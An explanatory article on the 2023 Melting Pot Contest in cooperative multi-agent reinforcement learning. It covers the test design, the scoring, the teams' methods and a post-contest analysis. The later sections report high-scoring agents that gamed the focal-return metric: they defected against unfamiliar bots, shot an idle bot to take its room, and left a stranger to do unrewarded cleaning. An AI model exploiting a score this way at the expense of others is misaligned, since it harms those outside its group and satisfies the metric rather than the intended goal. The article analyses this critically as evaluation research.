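# The NeurIPS 2023 Melting Pot Contest and what its results showed about generalized cooperation

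## What was the contest built to measure?

The 2023 Melting Pot Contest tested whether groups of game-playing AI agents could cooperate with players they had never met. Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity based in England), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind ran it as part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and each competing team submitted a group of agents. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report, states that eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier baseline. However, the winning entry was a set of hand-written rules, and high-scoring groups often did well at the expense of the unfamiliar players.

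### Why mixed motives, and why strangers

The organisers wanted to promote cooperative intelligence, which they defined informally as an agent's ability to "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and many kinds of partner. This definition excludes both agents that give everything away and agents that get rich by robbing their neighbours. The organisers modelled it on an older definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had equated intelligence with success at reaching goals in a wide range of environments.

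Trivedi and colleagues knew that social skills can do harm as well as good, since an agent that can make a believable promise can usually make a believable threat. Their stated aim was therefore "differential" progress, meaning progress on abilities that help with cooperation more than they help with everything else.

They therefore chose mixed-motive games, in which players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so that cooperation is beneficial but hard to achieve. Examples include sharing a resource that overuse can exhaust and providing a public good that everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute. Selfishness is no obstacle to cooperation when all players share one goal, and players have no reason to cooperate when one player's gain is always another's loss.

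The contest tested agents with strangers because agents that learn together tend to specialize in playing with one another. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the technical report on the test suite behind the contest, warns that researchers who never test for this may mistake it for progress. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the suite, illustrates the problem with a maker of self-driving cars. The firm cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or, if they sell well, most of the traffic, so they have to behave well in both cases. Taking too much from a shared resource may do no harm when one player does it but can ruin the resource when a whole group does.

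Unfamiliar co-players are also easy to produce. Leibo and colleagues point out that building a new test world for a single agent takes about as much work as designing a new computer game. When a world has several agents, testers can create a new test by keeping the same world and changing the other agents in it.

### How a test works

Every Melting Pot test has a physical part, called the substrate, and a social part, called the background population. The substrate is a game's map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of bots that the organisers train in advance to play the strangers. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and fixes how many players are bots and how many are the agents being tested.

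Each team has unlimited access to the substrate and may prepare its agents there however it likes. It then submits a group of agents, called the focal population, for the organisers to score. For each episode (one complete play of the game), the evaluation software draws focal agents from that population and fills the remaining places with bots. The focal agents get no further training at this stage. They cannot send messages, so they can signal to each other only through actions the others can see.

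Because agents were drawn from a team's submission, the team could not train one as a cleaner and another as a harvester and count on both being picked. Any division of labour had to form during play. A team could also submit a single agent, in which case copies of it filled every focal place.

Let $m$ be the number of focal agents in a scenario and $n$ the number of bots. If $m > n$, the scenario is in resident mode: the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. If $n > m$, it is in visitor mode, where a few focal agents have to work out the habits of an unfamiliar majority and fit in. (The main text of the contest report prints the visitor condition as $n < m$, which is just resident mode again; the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* has it right.)

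### How the organisers made the strangers

The designers trained the bots with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. They first chose a behaviour, such as cleaning a river only while others are cleaning it. A single reward function rarely produces such conditional behaviour, so they trained a network on several simple behaviours, each rewarded by its own event in the game. They then joined these behaviours with a short Python script of rules such as "if this event, run that behaviour". Agapiou and colleagues call the result a puppet.

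Inside the puppet, the current goal enters the neural network as an extra input. The network turns the goal into a vector $e$, produces several candidate policies $\pi_z$ (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and mixes them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z(e)\,\pi_z(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the bot observes, $a$ is an action, and the weights $\alpha_z$ depend on the goal. During training, the goal switches at random moments, and the bot earns reward for following the active goal. At test time, the script switches the goal.

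This was much easier than the contestants' task, because the designers could reward events that players cannot directly observe. A focal agent can learn only from its own view of the screen and its own reward.

Not all the bots were puppets. The aggressive bots in one game learned from the ordinary reward, but they trained alongside players who earned a bonus for shooting others, which made the bots quick to fight. The designers tested each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and discarded those that did not behave as intended.

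### The four games

The organisers chose four substrates, all two-dimensional grid worlds, from a suite of more than 50. Each player sees an 11-by-11 window of squares, with nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side, so no player sees the whole map. Agapiou and colleagues set out the rules described below.

Clean Up has seven players, and each gets a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard, more slowly as pollution builds up in a nearby river, and stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. Cleaning works only at close range, so a player has to leave the orchard to do it and earns nothing while away, which means each player would rather someone else did it. Players can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 50 steps.

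Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players and 348 berry plants, initially 116 each of red, green and blue. Eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A berry of the preferred colour is worth 2 points and any other is worth 1. On each step an unripe berry ripens with probability $5 \times 10^{-6} \times b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour on the map. When all the berries are unripe, the initial mix yields about one ripe berry every five steps, while a single colour would yield about three. Everybody gains from a monoculture, but the two groups prefer different colours, and replanting takes time that a player could spend eating what others have planted. A player who is shot by another freezes for 25 steps. A player shot again within 50 steps loses 10 points and is temporarily removed.

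Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena puts eight players on a map with green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player fires an interaction beam at another, the two play the classic dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Players can also cooperate partially, in proportion to the green resources in their inventory. Everyone starts with one resource of each colour, so a player who then gathers three green ones is 80 per cent a cooperator. Two such players earn 2.76 each, while two who gathered three red ones earn 1.56 each. In a mixed meeting, the mostly red player gets 3.84 and the mostly green one 0.84. After an encounter, both players leave the game for 50 steps and their inventories reset. Players cannot see what others are carrying,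 but they can watch what others pick up.

In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms. A player claims a wall by painting it. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives reward at random, at an average rate of 0.01 per step. Two shots destroy a wall for good or eliminate a player for the rest of the episode, and an eliminated player's walls become free to claim. The obvious peaceful division is for each player to keep to their own room, but one invasion can set off others because a player who goes out raiding leaves a room undefended.

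The 22 scenarios the organisers published illustrate the kinds of bots a focal agent might meet. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single focal agent joins seven "grim reciprocators", bots that cooperate until somebody defects on them once and then defect in every later encounter. In one Clean Up scenario, six focal agents share the river with a bot that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. In an Allelopathic Harvest scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green, and it is sensible for the four to give in and help plant green.

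### From rewards to a score

The organisers ranked teams on focal return, the average reward per focal agent. In the notation of Leibo and colleagues, with $N = m + n$ players in total,

$$\bar{R}(f \mid M, c, g) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\pi \mid M)\big]$$

where $M$ is the substrate, $f$ the focal population and $g$ the background population. The marker $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if player $i$ is a bot. $R_i$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect when everyone plays the joint policy $\pi$, and the expectation runs over the random draw of players from the two populations.

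Social welfare is the plain sum over all players, bots included:

$$w(\pi \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\pi \mid M)$$

Trivedi and colleagues chose the sum for simplicity and mention alternatives that give weight to equality or to the worst-off player. Their formal measure of cooperative intelligence is then an average of focal return over scenarios. For a method $F$ that produces a focal population $F(M)$ for each substrate,

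$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(M) \mid S)\, dP(S)$$

where $P$ is a distribution over scenarios $S$ that are meant to elicit cooperation.

Social welfare is central to the informal definition, but $w$ does not appear in this last formula, and the ranking left out the bots' rewards. Welfare was supposed to come in through $P$, because the organisers kept to scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting social welfare. But an agent can do well by cooperating in such a scenario and still do better by not cooperating, and focal return then favours the uncooperative agent. Some of the public scenarios are like this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge, a visitor facing bots that always cooperate gets the highest reward by always defecting. In Territory: Rooms, a bot that does nothing is an easy target, and eliminating it frees up its share of the map.

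An agent does not know in advance what kind of player it has met. If it defects at once, it does well against players who never retaliate but badly against those who respond to defection by defecting from then on. Over a broad enough mix of strangers, an agent that starts by cooperating and retaliates when provoked should therefore come out ahead. The design depends heavily on the mix being that broad, and on agents being unable to tell one kind of player from another before the first move.

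Raw rewards differ widely between games, so the organisers rescaled them for each scenario:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

$R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the focal returns of the worst and best baseline agents from Melting Pot 2.0. According to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, the scenario scores are averaged within each substrate, and the final score is the mean of the four substrate averages. Each substrate therefore counts for a quarter of the final score, however many scenarios it has. Clean Up had nine public scenarios and Allelopathic Harvest had three, so one Harvest scenario carried as much weight as three from Clean Up.

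A score of 1 means matching the best baseline in a scenario, which was often stronger than an ordinary learning algorithm. The baselines included "exploiters", agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained for a billion steps directly on a single test scenario, with the same bots that were meant to be unfamiliar to the agents being tested. In many scenarios the exploiter sets the mark of 1 and an agent that acts at random sets the 0. The contest report confirms that exploiters and a random policy were used in the normalization. For a time the leaderboard used these two as the end points in every scenario. The organisers then switched to the best and worst baseline in each scenario, and AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* notes that the two methods coincide for most scenarios. Where they do, an agent that scores above 1 has achieved something impressive, because it has done better with unfamiliar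 bots than the exploiter did after training with them.

In other scenarios, a score of 1 is easy to reach. In the Clean Up scenario where three free-riding bots join four focal agents, the exploiter did no better than random play. If the best and worst baselines are close together, the denominator is small, so a modest gain in apples produces a score far above 1. The final score is also an average, so a team can pass 1 overall because of very high scores in a few scenarios while trailing the baselines in others. It is harder to say how often an exploiter set the mark of 1 in the final's 51 scenarios, because the organisers generated those after Agapiou and colleagues had published their baselines.

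### Three phases

The contest offered $10,000 in prizes ($5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 for the top three), up to $50,000 in computing credits, and $10,000 in travel grants. It was advertised as a call for advances in multi-agent reinforcement learning, but AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* let participants design agents however they liked. They could therefore enter a hard-coded policy, in which a programmer writes the agent's behaviour as explicit rules.

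The development phase opened on 31 August 2023. Teams could submit twice a day, and the platform ran each submission for four episodes on each of the 22 public scenarios. Teams had the code and bots for these scenarios and could use them as they wished. For the two later phases, the organisers built 51 held-out scenarios and kept their code and bots private. These scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones and varied in the number of focal agents, the mode and the type of bot.

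A ten-day practice phase followed on 12 of the held-out scenarios, three from each game, with 20 episodes each. Submissions closed on 18 November, according to AIcrowd's updated timeline (the Cooperative AI Foundation's page, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, still gives the earlier date of 10 November). Each team then picked up to three of its submissions for the final evaluation, which ran on all 51 held-out scenarios from 22 to 28 November. The team's best result counted. The contest report gives 80 episodes per submission for this phase. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later reanalysis of the contest data, adds that eight weaker submissions got only 20.

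The 51 scenarios in the final test included the 12 practice scenarios, almost a quarter of the total. Teams never saw the bots in those 12, but at two submissions a day they could get up to twenty scores on them and adjust their agents after each one. The final was therefore a weaker test of how agents handled unfamiliar bots in those 12 scenarios than in the other 39.

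## Who entered, and how did the best entries play?

More than a hundred teams entered the contest, but only 23 reached the final. Trivedi and colleagues report over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants gives 672 submissions from 117 teams. The team counts agree, and the larger figures may both be right, since one is a count of people and the other of entries. But 600 people in 117 teams would average just over five per team, and the organisers capped teams at five until they raised the limit to ten partway through (AIcrowd, 2023). Either many people registered without joining a team, or the two figures are the same count with different labels.

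In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents. The other 44 in the foundation's count presumably never got an entry to run. Only 23 teams went on to the practice phase, and 23 entered the final. Eight teams beat the best baseline in each phase, though the organisers do not say whether they were the same eight. Eight is about a third of the finalists and a ninth of the teams in the development phase.

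### The ranking

Marlshmallows won the contest, and their code is in the public repository of Benjamin Swain, a co-author of the contest report. Team rookie, three students at Xiamen University in China, say they came second. Their paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024), gives that ranking in its abstract and conclusion, but its introduction, evidently written earlier, puts the team only in the top five. Their claim is consistent with the organisers' report, which says the top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others, and rookie reports a poor result in Allelopathic Harvest. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the methods of Tess-v1, monkey_king and MeltingTeam, which it places among the top six.

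The ranking of teams by focal return looks reliable. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the top 12 barely overlapped, and the ranking held when the organisers recomputed the scores without the best and worst quarters of episodes, although the gaps between teams shrank. Tešić and colleagues estimate an average normalized score of 1.20 across 26 of the final submissions, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 between submissions. Their average gives equal weight to each scenario rather than each game, so it is only a rough guide to the leaderboard.

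### Two teams wrote rules and three trained networks

The organisers supplied starter code that trained each agent separately with reinforcement learning, and most entries built on it. The platform allowed each focal agent one virtual processor and 3 GB of memory, which ruled out very large networks.

Marlshmallows and monkey_king wrote their agents' behaviour by hand. To follow a rule such as "go to the nearest ripe berry", an agent must first locate the berries, and it gets only an image. monkey_king's program checks the colour at chosen points in each square of the image to work out whether the square holds a player and, if so, the player's colour and which way it faces. Marlshmallows' agent finds routes by breadth-first search, which explores outward from the agent one step at a time, so the first route to reach the goal is also the shortest. In Territory: Rooms, the search treats any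 square that a bot could shoot at as an obstacle.

Rookie trained its agents, but it also began by turning the image into a list of objects. The team cut each view into squares, had people label the contents of 1,000 sampled frames, and trained an image-classification network (a ResNet) on the labels. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then tracked events over time. For each possible action, a final layer estimated a value $Q$, the future reward the agent could expect after taking it.

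To make the agents work as a team, rookie used value decomposition, which treats the value of a joint action as the sum of the agents' individual values:

$$Q_{tot}(\tau, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau^i, u^i; \theta_i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is everything agent $i$ has seen and done so far, $u^i$ is its action and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of its network. Training adjusts the weights to bring $Q_{tot}$ closer to a target, the team's reward on the current step plus the discounted value of the best joint action on the next:

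$$y_{tot} = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_{tot}(\tau', u'; \theta^-)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. The sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so at test time each agent can simply take its own best action without knowing what the others will do. Qin and colleagues preferred this to more flexible methods such as QMIX because those need the full state of the game during training, which slows it down. The reward $r$ is the sum over the agents in training. An agent therefore learns to value its teammates' gains as much as its own, but not the gains of strangers.

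Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to the game's own to steer learning. The team watched its agents periodically and adjusted the extra rewards when the agents' behaviour drifted from what it wanted. It trained them with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

MeltingTeam compared four standard algorithms and chose A2C and IMPALA. Both train one part of a network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, and IMPALA learns from many games running at once. The team added PopArt, a layer that keeps rescaling these estimates. This made training more stable, especially in Territory: Rooms, where rewards can grow by orders of magnitude. Tess-v1 also used PopArt.

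MeltingTeam also wanted its agents to meet varied partners, since agents that trained only against copies of themselves were often unstable and generalized poorly. It gave them "personas". At the start of each episode an agent drew one at random, and a prosocial persona earned more when the population's average reward rose, while an antisocial one earned less. The team tried several other ideas and dropped them:

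- A judging network that could see the whole map slowed training and brought no clear gain.
- Training with bots from the public scenarios was slow and did not help much.
- Switching scenarios between episodes made training unstable, because the rewards covered such different ranges.
- The team ran into implementation problems with contrastive predictive coding, a way of learning useful features from raw images, and gave up on it.

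The organisers' bots helped little, which is slightly surprising because the bots in the final were of similar kinds. The team blamed the slowness on its implementation, so this is weak evidence against training with bots in general.

### Clean Up: dividing the work without talking

In Clean Up, the focal agents have to split the cleaning and apple-picking without knowing how many teammates they have. Both rule-writing teams solved this by having the agents line up at the start.

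In monkey_king's version, each agent walks to a meeting point by the river and stands still. By step 30 nearly all of them have arrived and formed a line. All the agents run the same program, so each can count the line, find its own place in it and work out its role:

| Focal agents in the line | Always clean | Clean when needed | Eat apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
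| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | all the rest |

An agent that "cleans when needed" goes to eat when it has seen little pollution for a while and returns to the river when it has seen few apples. An agent takes this role by default if it misses the meeting because a bot shot it.

Marlshmallows lines its agents up along the west wall and assigns roles at step 35. The two agents nearest the water become cleaners, and the others at the wall only pick apples for the rest of the episode. Any agent that has not reached the wall becomes an extra cleaner. A cleaner leaves the river if, in the last 20 steps, it has seen no dirt or has seen enough other players in the water. The threshold is two players for the first cleaner and three for the second, so the second stays longer as other players join in. A cleaner that has gone to the orchard returns when it has seen no apples for three steps. These rules let the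 focal agents leave the cleaning to any strangers who are willing to do it.

The teams that trained their agents had to deal with the delay between cleaning and eating, since an agent that has never cleaned effectively may never see an apple grow. MeltingTeam rewarded its agents for each polluted square they cleaned, though less than for an apple, and gave every agent the group's average reward. Tess-v1's training environment recorded who had cleaned during the last ten steps and, whenever any agent ate an apple, rewarded the recent cleaners according to that record. Because this reward came only when somebody was eating, an agent could not get much reward by spraying at random and had to learn where to clean as well as how.

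In Clean Up, the Rookie team penalized its agents for standing on open ground, in an empty orchard or in a clean stretch of river, and trained four agents alongside one selfish bot. The team used no opening signal in this game, but Qin and colleagues report that it still ranked first there at one stage of the contest.

### Territory: Rooms: recognising teammates

Mistakes about who is a teammate do serious harm in Territory: Rooms, because elimination is permanent. Three of the five teams used methods that depend heavily on what an agent does in the first few dozen steps.

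Marlshmallows agents begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing the claiming beam, which paints walls and does no harm. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent classes it as a stranger. At the start an agent can typically see only four of the eight other players, so Swain added a second signal: when two players first come into each other's view, both must fire the claiming beam. Bots fire the beam to claim walls, so one might pass this test by accident. But a focal agent fires it only to greet the eight other players, so the program treats anyone who fires it more than eight times as a bot.

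After the opening, the agents claim every reachable wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot. From step 70 they also break through walls to reach more. A bot cannot fire twice in quick succession, so the agents track when it last fired and attack before it can fire again. An agent that is injured or has just fired retreats to the reachable spot farthest from any visible bot.

Rookie's agents identify themselves by painting only the middle of each of the four walls around them. Once they recognise one another, they start taking territory from everyone else. Qin and colleagues write that players in this game should be "extremely aggressive" and that the signal prevents fights between teammates.

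monkey_king's agents are more patient. They paint their own room until step 35, then stand in the middle and keep watch, repainting walls if a neighbour paints over them and shooting anyone who breaks in. After step 100 they take unclaimed walls next door, and after step 200 they invade the room above if most of its walls are unclaimed. They have no greeting signal, but a neighbour that keeps to its own room and claims its walls gives them little reason to attack. Two of these agents can therefore live side by side without knowing that they are on the same team.

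MeltingTeam's agents had the opposite problem and would not leave their rooms. The team trained them in three stages. First, a single agent explored a map full of idle players. Next, two copies of that agent trained together among seven idle players. They were rewarded for first claims and for shooting others, and penalized for being shot. A final stage with three or four learners helped only marginally. Tess-v1 also used one active agent and eight idle ones in three of its four parallel training games. It gave a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for eliminating a player.

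### Prisoner's Dilemma: five different answers

MeltingTeam believed the best strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against strangers, and Rookie thought much the same. But the agents had no reliable way to tell teammates from strangers in this game, and the two teams made quite different compromises.

- **Marlshmallows** collects red resources when it can see any and green ones otherwise. It interacts with the nearest available player once it has two of a colour. In practice it mostly defects, and does so against teammates too.
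- **monkey_king** collects five resources before interacting and begins by cooperating. After five defections against it, it switches to red resources and defects from then on.
- **MeltingTeam** changed the payoffs in training so that mutual cooperation earned 3 and every other outcome earned nothing. It also penalised agents for taking more than one resource, because greedy agents left the others with nothing to play with.
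- **Tess-v1** paid 30 for an encounter in which the agent cooperated, against 1 for picking up a green resource and −1 for a red one.
- **Rookie** fixed each agent as a cooperator or a defector at birth and let it gather only the matching colour. It barred the defectors from starting an encounter, to keep them from harming their teammates.

The winner's choice did not help it in Prisoner's Dilemma, because in resident mode its agents mostly met and defected against one another. Trivedi and colleagues found that the winning entry, from Swain's team, performed worst in this game of the eight entries they profiled.

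### Allelopathic Harvest: agreeing on red in advance

Most of the five teams decided before the game began which colour their agents would plant in Allelopathic Harvest. monkey_king, Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam made their agents plant red, including the agents that prefer green. Marlshmallows also planted red, though it submitted a second version built around green.

Tess-v1's first set of rewards gave 1 point each for eating a berry, replanting one as red and eliminating a player who planted another colour. The agents shot too often, so the team raised the reward for eating to 1.25 and halved the reward for eliminations. The agents also could not learn this game by playing only with copies of themselves. Eventually every player planted red, and with no offenders left, the agents lost the ability to deal with them. The team fixed this by making eight, and later twelve, of the sixteen players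 act at random. MeltingTeam got its best results with no reward for shooting and a penalty of 2 for being shot.

With a fixed colour, a team avoids the bargaining that makes the game hard. This works well when the focal agents are the majority, but badly when a few of them join bots that have already settled on green. MeltingTeam wanted to reward whichever colour was dominant on the map, but ran out of time.

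Rookie planned for its agents to recognise each other by colour. Once the berries were all one colour, the agents would turn themselves blue, which few other players choose. But the team's visualization had swapped the codes for red and blue, and the students found the error on the last day of the contest, too late to repair the damage.

### How much did the agents learn?

Trivedi and colleagues list rookie's entry as a cooperative reinforcement-learning solution and describe the success of deep reinforcement learning in the contest as significant progress. But people wrote important parts of it by hand, including the wall-painting signal, the blue badge, and the fixed roles in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rookie's opening move in Territory: Rooms serves the same purpose as the winner's. The designers of the other trained agents also made some of the main social decisions themselves, such as which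 colour to plant and whether to cooperate.

It is therefore hard to say how much of the learners' success came from learning. The clearest test would be to run rookie's agents with and without their pre-set strategies, but neither the team nor the organisers report such a comparison. According to rookie's notes, heavy use of the pre-set strategies sometimes interfered with the recurrent network's output.

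The organisers say hand-written rules won because they are easy to improve. A programmer can watch an agent fail, see which rule was at fault and change it. The games were simple enough for this to work, and Trivedi and colleagues expect trained agents to do better where the rules are harder to grasp. The time limit probably mattered too, because a new rule takes effect at once, while a new reward function requires another round of training. MeltingTeam gave up several ideas for lack of time.

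### Later work on the same games

No published result appears to have beaten the contest scores, largely because later researchers have not repeated the test. Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 entries without adding new ones. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports beating established baselines on Melting Pot games with unfamiliar partners. However, its method trains a single agent rather than a population, and its experiments use their own division into training and test scenarios.

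Work from 2026 is less closely related to the contest. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains small language models to play Clean Up as a team of seven, and counts the apples they collect in 150 steps. The models collected none before training. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Clean Up to check whether game characters keep to their assigned personalities. A classifier identified a character's persona from its behaviour 69 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, when choosing among ten personas. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns Territory: Rooms into a two-player race to claim the first wall.

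None of these results can be compared directly with the contest's scores. The organisers planned their next contest around language-model agents, in a different environment called Concordia. The 2023 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the AI systems of 2026 would do on the same 51 scenarios.

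## Did the high-scoring agents cooperate?

Many high-scoring agents cooperated well with their own teammates and badly with strangers. The ranking could not show this because it left out the bots' rewards. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues reexamined the games played by the top 12 submissions. They compared focal return with background return (the average reward per bot), worked out each team's results game by game, and watched videos of the agents.

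### What the strangers earned

Teams with a high focal return often had a low background return. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that these teams had optimised for rewards within their own group and that their agents failed to cooperate with the bots. The problem was worst in the hard-coded entries.

Under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a team can raise its score while lowering the bots' rewards. Suppose a focal agent meets a bot that has gathered three green (cooperative) resources. If the agent has also gathered three green ones, each of them earns 2.76. If the agent has gathered three red ones instead, it earns 3.84 and the bot earns 0.84. Switching to red therefore gives the agent 1.08 more and the bot 1.92 less. The two players' total falls by 0.84, but the team's contest score goes up.

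Trivedi and colleagues write that high focal return "often" came with low background return, but they give no correlation, and twelve teams is a small sample. The evidence for a contrast between hand-written rules and learning is even weaker. Only two of the five teams whose methods they describe in detail wrote their rules by hand, and one of those two won the contest, so it is hard to separate the effect of hand-written rules from the effect of being good at the game.

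A low background return also does not prove that anybody harmed the bots. The idle bot in Territory: Rooms never claims a wall, so it earns nothing whether the focal agents shoot it or leave it alone. But every team faced the same scenarios, so idle bots cannot explain why bots did worse with some teams than with others.

Background return is informative only alongside focal return, because a high background return can also be misleading. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises defecting bots' returns and lowers its own, which is not what the organisers meant by cooperative intelligence.

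### One stranger shot, another put to work

The organisers' main example of antisocial play comes from Territory: Rooms. Their video frames start with two focal agents and a bot, the only unfamiliar player in the game. A later frame shows a focal agent about to shoot the bot, and the last shows the two focal agents sharing the territory.

How bad this was depends on which kind of bot the agents shot, which Trivedi and colleagues do not say. The public scenarios with a single visitor in this game used either an aggressor or a bot that does nothing. Shooting an aggressor could be self-defence, while shooting an idle bot is just a way to get its room.

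The organisers' measure of social welfare is the total reward of all players, which the shooting would barely change. A painted wall gives the same reward whoever owns it, so the total stays the same when a wall passes from a bot to a focal agent. It falls only if players destroy walls or leave them unclaimed. If the bot was idle, the total would rise, because walls that had given no reward would now give some.

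The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a milder case from Clean Up, in which the bot cleans the river once a focal agent has started cleaning. The focal agents line up to recognise one another, get the bot to start cleaning, and then switch permanently to eating apples.

The organisers write that this does not necessarily lead to an antisocial outcome. That seems reasonable, because a clean river makes apples grow for everybody, whereas a wall in Territory: Rooms can reward only one player. Still, the stranger is left to do the cleaning, which earns no reward. The organisers do not report the bot's score in this game, so it is hard to say whether the bot benefited from the arrangement.

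### How one strong game could carry a team

The top two teams did extremely well in a few of the four games and very badly in others. The scoring system allowed this because the final score was a plain average over the games. The following scores are invented to show the effect:

| Invented scores | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
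| Team B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A score of 1 matches the best baseline. Team A scores below 1 in three out of four games, but its overall score is above 1 and higher than that of Team B, which beats the baseline in every game.

The scoring scale makes such results more likely. A team that plays one game as badly as the worst baseline scores 0 there, one point less than the best baseline. But scores have no upper limit, so a very high score in one game can make up for low scores in two or three others.

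Trivedi and colleagues think the top two teams probably overfitted their agents to certain games during training. This explanation does not fit either team very well. The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote rules and did no training. Its agents did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they defected against one another, which looks more like a poor choice of strategy than overfitting.

The other team was apparently the one named rookie. Its members, Qin and colleagues, report standout results in Clean Up and Territory: Rooms, and a result close to those of the other top teams in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest, which they attribute to mixing up the codes for red and blue. A programming error of this kind is weak evidence of how well their method generalizes.

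Some games were also harder for everyone. The organisers estimated the abilities of eight entries and found all eight weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Allelopathic Harvest.

### What the organisers would change

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the results:

1. Hard-coded policies overfitted to focal return more than trained ones did. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between teammates and bots, and had not allowed for programmers who would.
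2. Ranking teams on their scores in each game would have kept a team from winning on the strength of a few games.
3. Scoring entries on several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

The assumption about trained agents is reasonable when agents train only with copies of themselves. Their training never includes a stranger, so it doesn't reward recognising one. But some teams that used learning also wanted their agents to treat strangers differently.

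MeltingTeam is the clearest example. Its agents cooperated with strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma mainly because they could not easily tell strangers from teammates. The team wanted its agents to defect against strangers, but it ran out of time to work on the problem.

Rookie gave its agents some contact with outsiders during training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, seven of its own agents trained alongside one simple bot, and in Allelopathic Harvest, six trained alongside two. But the training method ignored the bots' rewards, so an agent could be rewarded for taking something from a bot, with no penalty for the bot's loss. Tešić and colleagues later found that several trained entries, like the top scorers, did well mainly in scenarios that did not call for prosocial abilities.

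The proposed ranking by game would probably have worked as intended. In the invented example, Team B beats Team A in three of the four games. But this ranking would not have helped the bots, because a team could still come first in every game by exploiting them.

The shooting in Territory: Rooms shows why the organisers asked for several measures of welfare. Total reward would not have revealed it, but a measure that gives weight to equality or to the worst-off player would have, at least if the bot had been earning something before it was shot.

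Two years before the contest, Melting Pot's designers, Leibo and colleagues, had proposed measuring background return to check whether the tested agents had harmful "side effects" on everyone else. They also suggested measuring inequality among the bots to see whether any benefit or harm was fairly shared. They kept focal return as the main measure because it was rigorous and easy to interpret.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the proposal and explained why total reward could not replace focal return across the whole suite. Some Melting Pot games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always another's loss, so the total is zero however the agents behave. But none of the contest's four games is zero-sum, and the organisers could have reported total reward and background return on the leaderboard from the start.

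The task would still have been hard if the score had included welfare. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Teams would have had to design an agent that benefits strangers without being easy to exploit.

### Was this overfitting?

Trivedi and colleagues conclude that several high-scoring entries overfitted "despite the zero-shot generalization structure". A model overfits when it does well on the cases used to build it and worse on new ones. The top entries don't clearly fit this definition, because they also scored well in the held-out scenarios. The teams set out to raise focal return, and it was high in the final.

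A simpler explanation is that the score left out social welfare, which is part of the organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence. A team could maximise its score and still not meet that definition. Testing against more varied bots would help with ordinary overfitting, but it would fix this problem only if exploiting the new bots didn't raise a team's score.

The organisers had expected their choice of scenarios to make cooperation necessary for a high score. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page for entrants, agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to attain a high return. In the organisers' later report, Trivedi and colleagues make the weaker claim that an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. This doesn't rule out higher-scoring strategies that don't promote social welfare, and the low background returns suggest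 that several teams found one.

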